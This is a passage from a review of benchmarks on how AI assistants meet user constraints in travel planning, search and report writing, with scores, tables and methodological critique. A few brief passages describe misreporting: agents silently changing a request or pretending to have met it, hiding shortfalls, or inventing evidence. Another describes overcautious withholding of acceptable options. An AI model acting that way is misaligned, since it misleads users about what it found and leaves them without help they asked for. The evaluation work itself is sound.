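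The tests of persistence and revocation above mostly use rules about form. An earlier benchmark, *CURATE*, by Alberts, Lupu and colleagues (2024), used facts about the user that could make some advice dangerous. The user mentions a severe allergy, a phobia, a trauma or a physical limitation in the first message, asks three trivia questions, and then asks for advice about an activity that the fact makes risky. To pass, the assistant must acknowledge the fact and take it into account.

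Ten then-current models passed 75.1% of these tests on average. When the user also mentioned a companion who wanted the risky activity, such as a partner who loves Pad Thai when the user is allergic to peanuts, the average fell by 22.4 points. With three such companions, it was 43.2%. Three companions with unrelated preferences lowered the average much less, so the drop came mainly from models giving other people's flexible preferences more weight than the user's strict constraint, rather than from the extra text.

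Adding the sentence "Consider my personal risks, sensitivities and constraints when you make recommendations for me" raised the average for six models from 47.8% to 94.6% in the version with two companions. A general instruction to be helpful and harmless raised it only to 51.5%. But the test doesn't penalise needless warnings, so some of the larger gain could have come with more withholding.

These results are mainly of historical interest. The strongest model tested, Llama 3.1 405B, was also the judge, and the newest was a preview of OpenAI's o1. The results still show that an assistant can fail to account for a user's allergy after only four messages, and that a competing wish can affect whether it fails more than the length of the conversation does.

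### What a simulated user can stand in for

With scripted users, researchers know exactly which constraints apply at every turn and can change when constraints are introduced while keeping the rest of the conversation fixed. Simulated conversations are therefore well suited to comparisons, such as testing whether constraints are harder to follow when they arrive one at a time. They are much weaker evidence of how often assistants break real users' constraints.

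The users in *SEQUOR* never react to the answers. A person who had asked for snarky replies would probably complain after a few polite ones. The recovery after each replacement suggests that repeating the request would help, so the benchmark may overstate how long such failures last. It is more realistic for users to stay silent when they can't see the violation, such as nuts in a sauce.

The simulated user in *AdaPlanBench* does react, but only by putting the judge model's findings into words. In a check of 166 turns, the judge's findings exactly matched those of most human annotators about 90% of the time. Real users may overlook a problem, accept it, or object without saying why. They also discover constraints by looking at options, as some travellers did in Sun and colleagues' interviews.

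Scripted messages also tend to state changes clearly. When Varshney and Yadav used reworded messages and new tasks, the untrained Llama model followed revoked rules 17% of the time, up from 11% in the original diagnostic. The new tasks may account for some of the difference, but people who hint that a condition no longer matters, or say so halfway through a longer message, could see errors more often than in these tests.

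## Tests of planning in simulated worlds

Many constraints in real planning depend on facts, such as whether a hotel is within budget or a museum opens on Mondays. To test these, researchers build a closed world, usually a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. The assistant receives a request, searches the database or reads an extract from it, and writes a plan. A program then looks up each item in the plan and checks the constraints. To check a budget, it uses the prices in the database, so an assistant can't pass by misquoting them. It adds up the cost of transport, rooms and meals for the number of people and nights, and compares the total with the user's limit.

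### *TravelPlanner* since 2024

*TravelPlanner*, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024, is the model for many later tests. Its database has nearly four million records, most of them flights, and its 1,225 requests are for trips of three, five or seven days. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for each one, so all the requests can be satisfied. Xie and colleagues then tightened each budget by basing it on the cost of the student's plan.

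Eight commonsense rules apply to every plan. Each entry must exist in the database, the plan must include all key information, each day's activities must be in that day's city, and the route between cities must make sense. The plan can't repeat a restaurant or an attraction, mix conflicting transport such as flights and the traveller's own car, or book a room for less than its minimum stay. Every request also sets a budget, and harder requests include up to three of these four constraints: a type of room, a house rule (such as allowing pets), a cuisine, and a ban on flying or driving.

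Only 0.6% of GPT-4-Turbo's travel plans met every constraint when it had to search for information itself, and 4.4% did when it was given all the information it needed. It had the most trouble with constraints that depend on several parts of the trip. For example, the cheapest room may require three nights when the traveller needs two, and a dinner that looks affordable may take the whole trip over budget. On the easiest requests, with the information supplied, 99% of its plans had a sensible route, but only 37% met the budget and 37% met the minimum-stay rule.

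A simple program that tried only to minimise cost met all the user's constraints in 31.8% of the test requests, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo. But it never satisfied all eight commonsense rules, so its overall score was zero.

Scores have since risen substantially. In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (March 2026) reported that 52.65% of their system's plans for the 1,000 test requests met every constraint, the best published result they knew of. The system combines a small Qwen model, trained on 45 other *TravelPlanner* requests, with a program that rejects any booking that would exceed the budget or repeat a venue.

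General-purpose models do much worse without this kind of help. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested models in ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 10.4% of requests, and GPT-5.2 succeeded on 13.8% of requests for five-day trips. Much of the progress on this benchmark has therefore come from systems built for the task, which may not resemble the assistant on a traveller's phone.

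### Timetables with little slack

None of *TravelPlanner*'s 13 rules concerns the time of day at which something happens. *WorldTravel* concentrates on timing, with 150 tasks in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Museums have fixed entry slots, restaurants close between lunch and dinner, and visits have minimum lengths. Consecutive activities must also satisfy

$$s_j \ge f_i + \tau_{ij} + \delta_j$$

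where *s*ⱼ is the start of the next activity, *f*ᵢ is the end of the previous one, *τ*ᵢⱼ is the travel time and *δ*ⱼ is the time needed for queues or security. If a visit ends at 12:30, the next museum is 20 minutes away and security takes 15 minutes, the traveller can't enter before 13:05. If the museum has slots at 13:00 and 15:00, only the second works, and everything later in the day has to move. The researchers blocked time slots and limited ticket availability until, in many tasks, only one timetable was possible.

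The assistant reads the facts either as text or from images of web pages. A plan is feasible if it meets every timing constraint. The benchmark scores price calculations and hotel choice separately. Telling GPT-5.2 to ignore both barely changed its results.

| Model | Feasible plans, from text | Feasible plans, from images | Timing constraints broken, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% | 19.33% | 21.92% |
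| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33% | 14.00% | 25.76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.67% | 2.67% | 32.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% | 8.00% | 32.87% |

Five people with graduate-level education tried a sample of 30 tasks, and 77.86% of their plans were feasible, so the tasks are hard even for people but far from impossible.

As in Vasileva's test, failures tend to occur together in the same plans. If GPT-5.2 broke each timing constraint independently at its average rate, only about 23% of its plans would be feasible, even with just six such constraints per task. In fact, 33% were feasible. Some clustering is expected because one badly timed museum visit can disrupt the rest of the day.

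For the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments, the researchers gave the models a structured list of all the opening times, entry slots, visit lengths and travel times. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans in 36.67% of cases, the same share as when it looked up the facts as text, so its problem on these tasks was fitting the facts into a timetable. The lower scores with images suggest that reading web pages adds further errors.

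Averaged over the ten models, the share of feasible plans fell from 36.3% with six or seven timing constraints to 18.3% with eight or nine, and to 3.4% with ten or eleven. The researchers describe this as a limit at around ten constraints. The second drop is proportionally larger than the first (81% against 50%) but smaller in percentage points, and tasks with more constraints may also be harder in other ways. With ten or eleven constraints, 13.5% of GPT-5.2's plans were still feasible.

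### Budgets and unreliable facts

Models often exceed budgets even when timing is less tight. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,150 requests for trips in China. Without tools for looking up prices, every model stayed within budget in less than 40% of its plans. The figure was 38.3% for GPT-4o and 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best overall score for plan quality.

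Most of the budgets were achievable. A rule-based planner with no language model, which put the budget first, stayed within it in 92.17% of cases. A second rule-based planner, which put the user's preferences and enjoyment first and could overspend moderately, stayed within budget in 62.73%. The first planner may therefore have met some budgets by sacrificing other things the user wanted.

Looking up prices seems to help assistants stay within budget. Claude Code, an agent that can use tools, did so in 57.03% of cases. Its rate was 81% on requests of medium difficulty but only 28% on the hardest, some of which had deliberately tight budgets. Chen and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary because the agent also used a newer version of Claude.

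Looking up facts helps only if the assistant finds the right ones. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the usual database with a frozen collection of 8,210 web documents and 4,146 images, including outdated opinions and conflicting reviews. Its 228 requests use cropped photos instead of names for some of the places the user wants to visit. A program compares details in the plan, such as train numbers and departure times, with a separate set of human-checked facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy on the most complex requests, but only 68.6% of its details were correct. A plan can therefore appear to meet a budget or a deadline while relying on a wrong price or a train that doesn't exist.

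Models got more facts right on complex requests than on simple ones but satisfied the user's preferences less often. The share of plans that satisfied them fell from 64.1% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 55.4% to 27.6% for OpenAI's o3. Xu, Tian and colleagues suggest that checking facts leaves the models with less capacity for preferences. A simpler explanation is that complex requests contain two to eight preferences, while simple ones contain one to four, so there are more ways to fail.

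In another comparison using the same requests, GPT-4o met the user's preferences in 42.5% of cases when it had to identify places from photos and in 63.2% when it received their names instead. The difference may also support the capacity explanation, but a model that misidentifies a place the user wants to visit will probably break a preference for that reason alone.

*VeriTrip* also has 14 planning rules on things such as the budget, travel dates and room capacity. GPT-4o met all of them in 5.56% of cases with photos and 13.16% with names. The list of rules allows plans to exceed the budget by 10%, but a code sample in the paper allows 50%.

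### Planning without searching

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts all the information in the request, so the assistant does not need to search. Its 467 problems cover more than 30 kinds of task, including staff rotas, hiring plans and the allocation of materials. A judge model compares each answer with a checklist of constraints, goals and format requirements.

| Model | Checklist items met | Answers meeting every item |
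|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 92.35% | 63.17% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning setting | 90.03% | 58.09% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.36% | 53.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning mode | 80.21% | 37.13% |

The best model met more than 90% of checklist items but made at least one mistake in over a third of its answers, usually a wrong calculation or assignment. It succeeded completely on 63.4% of problems with two to six items and 40.0% of those with 15 or more. Some items require the best possible solution, so an answer can fail without breaking any of the user's constraints. The judge model can also make mistakes that a program checking recorded facts would not.

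Results like these can become outdated quickly. In *WorldTravel*, GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans from text almost twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.1. Neither that test nor *PlanningBench* includes a GPT-6 model, so their scores probably understate what the newest assistants can do, by an unknown amount.

*PlanningBench* also shows that planning skills can transfer between tests. Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 300 of their problems, and its success rate on *TravelPlanner*'s test requests rose from 35.72% to 47.93%. Even before this training, the model scored far above the 13.8% that Qiu and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2, which suggests that the two groups ran the benchmark differently. *TravelPlanner* scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

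### Limits on how an assistant uses its tools

An assistant may also have to obey rules about how it works, such as a cap on the number of searches or a requirement to get authorisation before opening a file. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks, which had an average of seven out of twelve possible kinds of constraint. The twelve kinds cover the number of steps, the order in which the model uses its tools, the inputs each tool accepts, and the length, format and content of the final answer. A program checks every step and notifies the model when it has broken a rule.

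No model completed more than 20% of the tasks while obeying every constraint. The models broke constraints in more than half of cases, most often those on the number of steps and the final answer. They also had difficulty correcting themselves after detailed feedback, so telling an assistant what it did wrong may not be enough to fix a plan.

These results are weaker evidence about ordinary users' constraints than the travel tests are. Travellers rarely care how many searches an assistant makes, although they may care about the length of the answer. Ye and colleagues also used a language model to add the constraints to existing tasks and chose most constraint types at random, so the combinations may be more demanding than those in everyday use.

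### Why longer plans fail

Bui and colleagues compared their system with a planner that used the same model, training and tools but planned the days in order. Their system first divides the budget among the days and then plans each day separately. The table shows how often each stayed within budget on five-day trips.

| Day | Sequential planner | *HiMAP-Travel* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 76% | 95% |
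| 5 | 42% | 91% |

Bui and colleagues suggest that search results and notes pile up as the sequential planner works, weakening the model's attention to the budget stated at the start. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the decline may have a simpler cause. If the daily figures compare the running total with the budget for the whole trip, a plan that overspends on day three is still over budget on day five. The share of plans within budget could then fall but never rise, even if the model's attention to the budget stayed constant.

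The better results for *HiMAP-Travel* don't show how well the model itself follows constraints either, because a program rejects bookings that would exceed the budget. This would keep compliance high even if the model ignored the budget. When Bui and colleagues removed the program, the share of plans meeting every constraint fell from 52.78% to 43.2% on the 180 validation requests.

*HiMAP-Travel* beat the sequential planner by about 11 percentage points on the easy and medium thirds of the test requests, but by only 3.4 on the hardest third. This also counts somewhat against overloaded attention as the main problem, because one might then expect the largest gains on the longest and most complicated trips.

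The size of the decline is also uncertain. In another table in the same paper, the sequential planner exceeds the budget in only 2.8% to 7.1% of cases, depending on difficulty. That is hard to reconcile with 58% being over budget by day five.

### What fixed workflows reveal

Qiu and colleagues left less of the planning to the model. In their system, an expert writes the procedure as a program, which decides what happens at each step and calls the model only for limited tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a list. The program removes every restaurant already in the plan before giving the model the list, so the model can't choose the same one twice.

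They compared this fixed workflow with ReAct and with ATLAS, a Google system in which separate agents search, track constraints, plan and check. (It is unrelated to *ATLAS-Bench*.) All three used Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the number of violations they report over 1,000 tasks.

| Type of violation | ReAct | ATLAS | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commonsense rules | 835 | 275 | 11 |
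| Repeated restaurant | 156 | 20 | 0 |
| Minimum stay | 72 | 33 | 0 |
| User-stated constraints | not given | 265 | 336 |

The fixed workflow nearly eliminated commonsense violations but broke more user-stated constraints than ATLAS. The commonsense rule against repeating restaurants is the same for every trip, so an expert can write it into the program in advance. Budgets, cuisines and room types vary between requests, and the workflow mostly left those to the model. Qiu and colleagues say adding checks for them would close the gap, but did not test this.

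*HiMAP-Travel* suggests that such checks would help but would not prevent every violation. Its program enforced the budget, yet the final plans met it for only 71% of the validation requests. The program did not enforce the required room type or the house rules, which the plans met for 43% and 33% of requests.

Models also break rules they have been told to follow. Qiu and colleagues added all 13 of *TravelPlanner*'s rules to the instructions for ReAct, ATLAS and a third system, then tested the systems on 100 tasks. The best of the three scored 24.5, compared with 37.2 for the fixed workflow. The size of the gap is uncertain because all these scores are much lower than the paper's main results imply on the scale it describes. Still, the comparison suggests that stating a rule is less reliable than making it impossible to break.

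More seriously, the violation counts conflict with another reported result. Qiu and colleagues count 11 violations in total, but they also report that 54.44% of the workflow's plans met all the commonsense rules, which would mean at least 455 plans in 1,000 broke one or more. That percentage can't come from 1,000 tasks, but it matches 98 out of 180, the size of *TravelPlanner*'s validation set, so the workflow may have been tested on fewer requests than the other systems. The zero counts are more credible than the totals because they follow from how the program works.

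Read with the same caution, the paper's results by trip length also test the idea that models forget constraints as a plan grows. ReAct succeeded on 18.6% of three-day trips and 5.3% of seven-day trips. The fixed workflow's rate also fell, from 52.1% to 24.6%, but forgetting the remaining budget or the restaurants already used can't explain that drop, because its program keeps track of both.

Longer trips create more opportunities for error. If each day had the same independent chance of going wrong, the three-day results would imply success on 2% of seven-day trips for ReAct (0.186^(7/3)) and 22% for the fixed workflow. Both succeeded more often than that. Models may still lose track of constraints in long plans, but these results can be explained without assuming that models become less reliable from one day to the next.

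## Tests of search and recommendation

Most of the planning tests above supply a database in which every price and opening time has its own field. On the open web, an assistant first has to find pages that might contain the answer. This step can lead to violations because search systems usually rank pages by how well they match the topic of a request, and a page can match the topic closely but break one of the user's constraints.

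### Why the wrong page ranks highly

*CoDeR* (Yin, Tang and Du, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a quiet hotel away from noisy nightlife. In a review of one hotel, a guest complains about noisy nightlife, so the review shares several words with the request. A review of another hotel mentions soundproofing and quiet back rooms. A standard search system may rank the first review higher, although it describes what the user wants to avoid. Many such systems turn the request and each review into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then rank the reviews by how similar their numbers are to the request's. "Noisy nightlife" and "no noisy nightlife" get similar numbers because they concern the same subject.

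Yin and colleagues tested search systems with three sets of about 100 queries, one each for opposites, negation and exclusion. The documents for each query include some that satisfy its condition, some that break it and some that are only on the same topic. BGE, a standard system, ranked a document that broke the condition in its top two for 81% of the queries on opposites, 90% on negation and 70% on exclusion.

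Their own system adds a second score. They trained it on groups of three texts: a query, a passage that satisfies it, and a passage on the same topic that breaks it. In the simpler of two versions, the final score of document *d* for query *q* is

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \alpha\, s_T(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\, s_C(q,d)$$

where *s*_T measures the match in topic and *s*_C the match with the condition. For these tests *α* was 0.2, so the condition had four times the weight of the topic. The three rates fell to 60%, 51% and 50%.

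A violating document in the top two is less serious than one ranked first, because the right document may still be first. On NevIR, a published test of negation, BGE ranked a violating document first for 19.6% of queries, and the new system did so for 15.4%. Every query in these tests has a plausible wrong document, which may not be true of ordinary searches. It is unclear whether better ranking leads to better answers. In a trial with 20 questions, a language model answered six correctly using BGE's results and eight using the new system's.

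### Queries with "and", "or" and "not"

In *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen search methods on queries that combine conditions. On QUEST, whose queries ask for things described on Wikipedia, the best methods found about 42% of the right answers in their top 100 results. BM25, an older method that matches words, found 20%.

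The newer methods may have done better because they had learned which things tend to go together, not because they applied the conditions. To remove that advantage, Degenhart and colleagues used 50,000 invented people with arbitrary lists of likes and asked questions such as "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" BM25 now found 84% of the right answers, while LogiCol, one of the two best methods on QUEST, found 1.7%. No other method that compresses a whole query into one list of numbers found more than 13%.

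This doesn't mean word matching is a good way to find a quiet hotel. The invented people's likes appear in exactly the words of the query, whereas a review may describe a quiet room without using the word "quiet". Word matching also has no natural way to handle "not". In an example from *ScholarQuest* (2026), agents that search for academic papers were asked for work on remote replication but not local replication. They used the excluded term as a keyword and found none of the eight target papers.

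Degenhart and colleagues tested a method that subtracts the excluded term from the numerical form of the query. On "A but not B" queries, it raised a ranking score from 0.17 to 0.37 on a scale of 0 to 1, but it scored only 0.09 on "A and B" queries.

Language models did much better at judging candidates than search systems did at finding them. When GPT-OSS-120B received a list that included every right answer, it scored 0.97 out of 1 for putting right answers at the top. Degenhart and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding the candidates. This is plausible, but the lists were more favourable than most real search results, with an average of about 37 right answers and only ten wrong ones, five of which were irrelevant.

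### Conditions that must hold together

A page can mention every constraint in a request without satisfying the request. For example, a hotel's page may list quiet rooms and rooms under £100 when the hotel has no quiet rooms under £100. *ProSearch* (Liang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 1,515 queries for laboratory methods, each with three to five constraints. A paragraph counts as relevant only if a single experiment in it meets all of them.

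The best of 19 search systems scored 0.290 on a ranking scale from 0 to 1. Its score rose to 0.474 when a second model reordered its top 100 results. Liang and colleagues examined 300 of the system's highest-ranked wrong results, two for each of 150 queries, and found that 90% broke at least one constraint. In one case, the user wanted a growth medium other than RPMI for a type of cell, and the system returned a paragraph in which researchers grew those cells in RPMI.

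The 90% is a share of the wrong results only, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten search results break a constraint. It mainly shows that the system usually found the right topic, because under this benchmark's definition a paragraph about the right kind of experiment is wrong only if it fails a constraint.

Assistants can improve their results by searching more than once. On 30 of the queries, a single web search returned at least one relevant passage in its top ten 30% of the time, compared with 80% for an agent that reworded the query and searched again. Only 35% of the passages in the agent's top ten met every constraint, so it still had to check what it found.

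Agents don't always do this checking. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes a task with one condition to check in a database and another on the web. One agent repeatedly answered "Alaska", which met only the database condition. Another compared the two sets of candidates and found Vermont, which met both. In *Shopping Companion* (2026), agents have to recall a shopper's preferences from earlier conversations and find a suitable product. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of cases, and most of the failures came from mistakes in using its tools, including insufficient verification.

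### Recommending places in *ATLAS-Bench*

*ATLAS-Bench*, the source of the restaurant example at the start, tests both the search and the recommendation. It has 1,200 requests, 400 each for the districts of Chaoyang in Beijing, Huangpu in Shanghai and Dabancheng in Urumqi. Zhang and colleagues took real searches from the map platform and had a language model add constraints to them. Three quarters of the requests have more than one constraint, and 196 (16.3%) cannot be satisfied because their strict constraints conflict.

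The assistant receives the request, the time and the user's location. It can search for places, search reviews, read the reviews of a particular place, and look for places within a given distance. After at most five rounds of searching, it recommends up to ten places or reports that none qualifies. A judge model gives each recommendation one of three verdicts:

- **Qualified:** evidence supports every strict and flexible constraint.
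- **Acceptable:** evidence supports every strict constraint, and the assistant discloses any flexible constraint that the place misses or that it could not verify.
- **Unacceptable:** the place breaks a strict constraint or lacks evidence for it, the assistant hides a shortfall, or the evidence is invented, distorted or about another place.

The table gives the results for all 11 models, with reasoning switched on where it was optional. The first column of figures shows the constraint satisfaction rate. The second is similar but also gives credit for constraints met by unacceptable places. The third shows the success rate on satisfiable requests.

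| Model | Constraints met, acceptable places only | Constraints met, all places | Requests with an acceptable place | Places per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 71.5% | 84.3% | 67.3% | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.3% | 85.2% | 76.2% | 1.88 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 67.7% | 81.2% | 69.0% | 1.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.2% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 1.82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.2% | 77.9% | 82.9% | 2.98 |
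| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.3% | 76.1% | 84.0% | 3.09 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.9% | 75.1% | 85.3% | 3.07 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.9% | 74.3% | 82.4% | 2.83 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.9% | 74.2% | 84.7% | 3.38 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 77.0% | 73.9% | 2.05 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.0% | 71.4% | 57.7% | 1.81 |

### Satisfying constraints or giving an answer

Apart from the two Qwen models at the bottom, the models rank in nearly opposite orders in the first and third columns, so the contrast between GPT-6-Luna and GLM-5.3 is part of a wider pattern. Models that recommend fewer places tend to be more reliable about them, but they more often leave the user without an acceptable option.

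The first two columns put limits on how many recommendations were unacceptable. Constraints credited only in the second column belong to unacceptable places, so for GLM-5.3 such places account for at least 18% of the total (75.1% − 56.9%). They can't account for more than about 43%, because acceptable places contain at least the 56.9% credited in the first column. The same calculation for GPT-6-Luna gives a range of about 13% to 29%. (These shares give more weight to places recommended for requests with many constraints.)

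Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-6-Luna's low success rate to its tendency not to relax flexible constraints. If so, in many of its failures it withheld a place that missed a preference but would have been acceptable with a short disclosure. They don't divide each model's failures into empty answers and bad recommendations, so it is uncertain how often this happened. GPT-6-Luna's caution may also have helped it reach the highest factual accuracy, 95.6%, since an answer that recommends nothing contains little that could be wrong.

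A model can improve on both measures at once. Turning on reasoning in the three smaller Qwen models raised their constraint satisfaction rates by 6 to 8 points and their success rates by 1 to 8 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat GPT-5.6-Luna on both measures. The trade-off is clearest among the strongest models, which differ more in how readily they recommend something.

Extra searching, by contrast, mostly produced more answers. When Zhang and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B search for five rounds instead of two, with reasoning off, its success rate rose from 73% to 80%, but its constraint satisfaction rate stayed at about 55%.

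The success rate also varied by district, averaging about 80% in Chaoyang and Dabancheng but 64% in Huangpu across all the configurations tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Huangpu was harder because it combines many candidate places with complicated requests. The complexity probably matters more, because Chaoyang has over four times as many places as Huangpu and still had a higher success rate. Requests averaged 3.1 constraints in Huangpu, 2.4 in Dabancheng and 2.2 in Chaoyang.

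### When no place qualifies

When a request could not be satisfied, assistants correctly reported that nothing qualified 87.5% of the time in Chaoyang and 75.6% in Dabancheng. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when few places are available, assistants may pick an unsuitable one just to provide an answer. They give no figures by model, so it is unclear whether GPT-6-Luna's caution made it better at recognising these requests.

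A single refusal rate also omits differences that matter to users. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for describing how agents behave, lists four ways an agent can respond to a request that can't be satisfied: say so and stop, say so and offer an alternative, change the request without telling the user, or pretend to have met it. Someone looking for a restaurant late at night would probably rather hear "Nothing nearby with parking is open now, but this place opens at seven" than be told only that nothing is available. *ATLAS-Bench* would still class that suggestion as unacceptable because it breaks a strict constraint, even though the assistant says so.

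### One day trip, planned in two ways

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-Max on a single longer task, planning a couple's day out in Chaoyang. When the model planned the whole day at once, it gave a brief overview with a constraint satisfaction rate of 77.8%. When they split the day into seven requests and merged the answers, the plan was more detailed, but its rate fell to 57.8% and it failed the factual check. They considered the detailed plan more useful despite its errors.

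This is one case with one model, so it can't show that splitting up a plan generally makes it worse. Bui and colleagues' travel planner kept to budgets better when it planned each day separately, although a program was enforcing the budget. The day trip does illustrate how comparing violation rates can be misleading, because a vague plan contains fewer claims that could turn out to be wrong.

### Correct values under the wrong filter

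Much information is available only after the user has set filters on a website. If an assistant is looking for Saturday's price and the hotel site resets the date to tonight, it can copy the price accurately and still give the wrong answer. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of search with 100 tasks on specialised public sources, such as databases of consumer complaints, water quality and scientific papers. The agent has to find the right website, set its filters and return a table.

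The table gets two scores. The field-level score counts each correct value, while the row-level score counts only rows in which every value is correct. Both penalise missing and extra entries.

| System | Field-level score | Row-level score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.2% | 43.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 54.2% | 41.5% |
| Google Search AI Mode | 14.9% | 2.4% |

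Li and colleagues say the gap is consistent with agents copying correct values after losing the right filter settings. Some gap would appear anyway, as it does between the rate of meeting each constraint and the rate of meeting all of them. The researchers' step-by-step review of 156 failed attempts is better evidence. They traced nearly two thirds to agents searching the wrong part of the data or applying the wrong criterion, often after reaching the right website.

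In one of these attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to analyse complaints to a US financial regulator that contained the word "medical" or "doctor". But it searched for "medical bills" or "doctors" and got 2,311 complaints instead of 585. It ran the whole analysis on those complaints, and every value in its answer was wrong. A user who saw only the finished table would have had little reason to suspect the error.

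More detailed instructions may do little to prevent this kind of error, at least in the systems Li and colleagues tested, which predate GPT-6. The researchers wrote each task in two versions, one that explained how to narrow down the data and one that gave only the goal. On average, the version with the explanation scored 1.9 points higher on fields but 2.2 points lower on rows.

### Written reports

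Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DailyReport*, tested 17 systems on 150 requests based on trending topics, such as listing the Chinese universities in the 2026 QS top 100 and analysing their strengths and weaknesses. They broke each request into subtasks using nine kinds of constraint:

- the content to include
- its scope, such as a period, place or type of source
- how complete it must be
- exact quantities, such as a number of items
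- format
- the setting or data that the user supplies
- style and point of view
- actions and rules to follow
- the purpose that the report must serve

A judge model scored each subtask on whether the report followed the instruction and, where relevant, whether its facts were accurate and its reasoning sound. Facts and reasoning counted only to the extent that the report followed the instruction, so a report that left out a requested list of universities would earn no credit for the list's accuracy.

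All 17 systems scored between 92% and 99% on following instructions, but they met every criterion in only 12% to 48% of subtasks. Factual accuracy was the main weakness, at 61% to 84%. Instruction scores were a poor guide to overall results. Grok 3 Deep Research had the lowest instruction score, yet only the two systems based on GPT-5.4 met every criterion in more subtasks.

The high instruction scores are weak evidence that the systems respected constraints that depend on facts. If a report lists a university ranked 130th under the heading "QS top 100", it breaks the user's constraint. But Han and colleagues use web searches to check facts, not to score instructions, so this mistake may lower the factual score without affecting the instruction score.

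Han and colleagues also calculated how satisfied a user would be, weighting the most important subtasks more heavily. On a scale where 1 is unhelpful, 2 deficient, 3 acceptable and 4 perfect, the best system, GPT-5.4 with search tools, averaged 2.89. No system's average reached the acceptable level, a result they stress, but most of GPT-5.4's reports could still have been acceptable. Qwen Deep Research had the lowest average, 2.17, even though it scored 93% on following instructions.

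## Strict and flexible constraints compared

Tests that include both strict and flexible constraints give little reason to think that strictness itself makes a constraint harder to meet. It seems to matter more whether the assistant can check a constraint, and what it does when it can't meet all of them at once. Comparing different benchmarks can't show whether assistants break strict constraints more often than flexible ones, because the tasks, models and scoring rules differ.

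### Success rates by type of constraint

The most direct comparison comes from the restaurant and place searches in *ATLAS-Bench*. For requests that could be satisfied, Zhang and colleagues calculated the success rate of those containing each type of constraint, averaged over 14 model configurations.

| | Objective | Subjective | Cost of subjectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 72.8% | 60.4% | 12.4 points |
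| Flexible | 75.9% | 69.7% | 6.2 points |
| Cost of strictness | 3.1 points | 9.3 points | |

Assistants did worst on requests with a strict, subjective condition such as "must be quiet". Zhang and colleagues suggest that subjective conditions are harder to verify than facts, and that flexible conditions leave more room for compromise than strict ones.

These are success rates for whole requests, not for individual constraints. A request for a nearby restaurant that must be quiet and should cost around ¥60 counts towards three of the four figures. If the assistant finds only noisy places, all three figures fall, even if every place is nearby and costs ¥60. The average request contains about 1.6 of the four constraint types. Nearly three quarters of requests contain a strict objective constraint, so the figure for that type was likely to be close to the overall average of 74.8%.

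Flexible constraints are also scored more leniently, because a recommendation can miss one and still be acceptable if the assistant says so. Suppose an assistant finds a quiet restaurant for 60% of requests, and for another 10% recommends a noisy one and admits that it is noisy. Its success rate is 60% if "quiet" is a strict constraint and 70% if it is flexible, although its behaviour is the same. That gap is about as large as the 9.3 points in the table. An assistant could miss flexible constraints more often than strict ones and still score higher on the flexible ones.

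The mix of districts also affects the figures, but in the other direction. More than half of the requests with a flexible objective constraint come from Huangpu, the district with the lowest success rate. If only the district mattered, these requests would succeed about 71% of the time and requests with a strict subjective constraint about 76%, but the flexible objective ones actually succeed more often. After a rough correction for district, the success rate for strict objective constraints is about 6 points lower than for flexible objective ones, up from 3 points before the correction. For subjective constraints, the gap between strict and flexible stays at about 9 points. The corrected success rate for subjective constraints is lower than for objective ones by about 15 points when the constraints are strict and 12 points when they are flexible.

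The evidence that subjective constraints are harder than objective ones is fairly strong, since the scoring rule treats both alike. There is only weak evidence that strict constraints are harder than flexible ones. The uncorrected 3.1-point gap could be due to chance, as only about 380 requests contain a flexible objective constraint, and the 9.3-point gap could come entirely from the scoring rule.

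A better test would send each request twice, once with "must be quiet" and once with "preferably quiet", and count how often the recommended place was quiet. Zhang and colleagues did not do this. They could also have reported results separately for the 300 requests with only one constraint, which would at least stop failures on one constraint from counting against another.

### Dropping the "soft" part of a travel plan

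Another approach is to remove the flexible constraints and see whether the assistant does better on the strict ones. *WorldTravel* tested something similar by telling four models to ignore the "soft" constraints and concentrate on producing a workable timetable.

| Model | From text, full task | From text, timing only | From images, full task | From images, timing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% | 33.33% | 19.33% | 21.33% |
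| GPT-5.1 | 16.67% | 20.00% | 2.67% | 8.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% | 17.33% | 8.00% | 6.00% |
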